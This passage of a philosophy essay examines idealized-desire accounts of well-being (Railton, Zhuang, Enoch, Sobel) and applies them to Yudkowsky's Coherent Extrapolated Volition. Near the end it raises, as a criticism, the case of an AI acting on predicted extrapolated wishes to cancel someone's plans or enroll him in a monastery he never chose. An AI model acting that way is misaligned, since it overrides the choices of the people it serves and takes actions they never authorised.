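| How an observer could know | Zhuang's objection |
|---|---|
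| The observer couldn't know; only David-Plus could | David's good rests on unexplained personal desires, so the account is circular |
| From what David already likes | David's good depends on his state of mind, so it isn't independent of him |
| From what David would like if he were idealized | The actual David may feel nothing for music, so he has no reason to go |

Railton can answer both the earlier circularity charge and the case of a David who feels nothing for music by appealing to facts about David's psychology, including his ability to acquire new tastes. Railton needs facts that are independent of what people think about David's good, and facts about David's tastes meet that requirement. Zhuang would object that this makes David's good depend on his state of mind, but a fact can be about someone's mind without being a matter of his opinion. Whether an aspirin would relieve David's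 headache depends partly on what he feels, yet he can be wrong about it. He might also be wrong in thinking that music bores him.

Zhuang considers the reply that people share many basic interests, and that this is how we can tell what would be good for others. He accepts that shared interests help us guess what an idealized person would choose but denies that they explain how we could know. For example, music may be good in itself for many people without our knowing that it is good for David. He adds that Lonnie's case seems convincing only because we all share Lonnie's wish to be well, so we guess correctly what Lonnie-Plus would want and wrongly credit the theory. This is a good reason to test such theories on music rather than dehydration, though it doesn't show that Railton's explanation of Lonnie's case is wrong.

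The dilemma is most persuasive where it repeats Johnston's "So what?" Suppose David would love the festival if he went, but doesn't care when he hears this. Railton can say that most people would feel some pull toward going, and that theories of value start from such psychological facts. If David feels no pull, Railton can still say that the festival would be good for him, but he has no further argument that David must care.

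### Who chooses the idealized self

All these arguments refer to *the* idealized self, but A could be idealized in many ways. If we choose among them without consulting A's opinions, full information seems the least arbitrary option, because it leaves A+ with no facts to learn. But if facts alone don't determine what A should want for its own sake, A+ could know all of them and still be torn between the peace of a monastery and adventure at sea. We might resolve his conflict by giving him more empathy, a calmer temper or a greater respect for consistency, but each of these additions favors some values over others.

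We could let A decide how to idealize himself. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, and Yudkowsky takes a similar approach when he tells the AI to extrapolate Fred as Fred wishes. But A may be as undecided about how to make up his mind as he is about the monastery. It also isn't obvious why his wishes about his own desires should outrank those desires. If he wants revenge and wishes he didn't, he has two conflicting wants, and we need a reason to favor the second. And if we treat his present opinion about how to reflect as final, he can't be wrong about it, although people often change their minds about how best to think.

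Asking instead how an idealized A would want to be idealized is circular. A's approval after the fact doesn't help much either. Imagine a silent retreat that turns almost everyone who attends into a person who cares only about inner peace. The teachers tell no lies, and the participants leave convinced that they have finally seen what matters. A might call this brainwashing before he goes, but he would call it insight afterwards. If A+ has to experience everything, he has to attend, and we can't tell from his later gratitude which description was right. We could have ten copies of A check the result, but we might then want more copies to check the first ten.

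One response is that A can treat his possible selves as advisors and decide how far to trust each of them, rather than look for the one idealized self whose verdict is correct. These decisions partly create his values, because no fact about what he would want under some condition obliges him to want it now. Suppose he learns that more knowledge and confidence would turn him into a ruthless businessman. He may take this as a warning about himself and resolve to become someone else. People often react this way to unwelcome predictions about their own character, and it would be strange to tell A that he had misunderstood his own good.

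A can still make a mistake when he chooses in this way. If every advisor he could take seriously tells him not to drink the bleach, he is wrong to drink it, even if they disagree about the monastery. How much he should defer beyond that may depend on how settled his values are. If he hardly knows what he values, he has much to gain from the opinion of a better-informed self. But if he has thought hard about his commitments, deferring also carries a risk, since he might give them up for the result of a process he doesn't understand.

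One drawback is that A now decides how much authority A+ has, even though we introduced A+ because A's wants were unreliable. A man who trusts nobody could dismiss all his advisors, and we could show him he was wrong only where his own wants already gave him a reason to listen.

### Which of these arguments apply to CEV

Enoch's objection applies to theories on which idealized desires *make* things good. CEV guides what an AI does, and if extrapolation is only a way to find out what is valuable to people, its designers can give the same reason for idealizing as the owner of the watch. They must then explain what makes those things valuable and give some evidence that extrapolation detects it. Yudkowsky later defined what is right as the result of an extrapolation, which rules out this defense, so Enoch's question applies directly to that definition.

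A helper also has a simpler reason to correct mistakes. Fred asked for the diamond, so an AI doesn't need a theory of Fred's good to justify opening box B. Sobel's reply supports the same correction, since Fred wanted box A only as he falsely imagined it. Neither reason extends easily to a wish that Fred would form only after changes he can't now understand.

Alienation matters more for CEV than for Railton's theory. If Railton's theory implies that David would love the festival, he can still stay at home, but an AI acting on CEV might cancel his other plans. Zhuang's complaint about circularity makes little difference to CEV, because an AI that can predict what David would want doesn't have to explain what makes music good for him. But Zhuang's worry that the actual David may get nothing from what an idealized David wants becomes a practical problem that could affect billions of people at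 once.

The variety of possible idealizations is a problem for CEV even if CEV doesn't define anything, because the programmers have to start with one of them. If no procedure is correct, they are making a choice that each person might have made differently. Yudkowsky lets the extrapolated people replace the procedure, but by then it has already influenced who they are. And if A partly makes his values by choosing, predicting his choice is no substitute for letting him make it. If an AI correctly predicted that he would pick the monastery and enrolled him, he would become a monk without having decided to.
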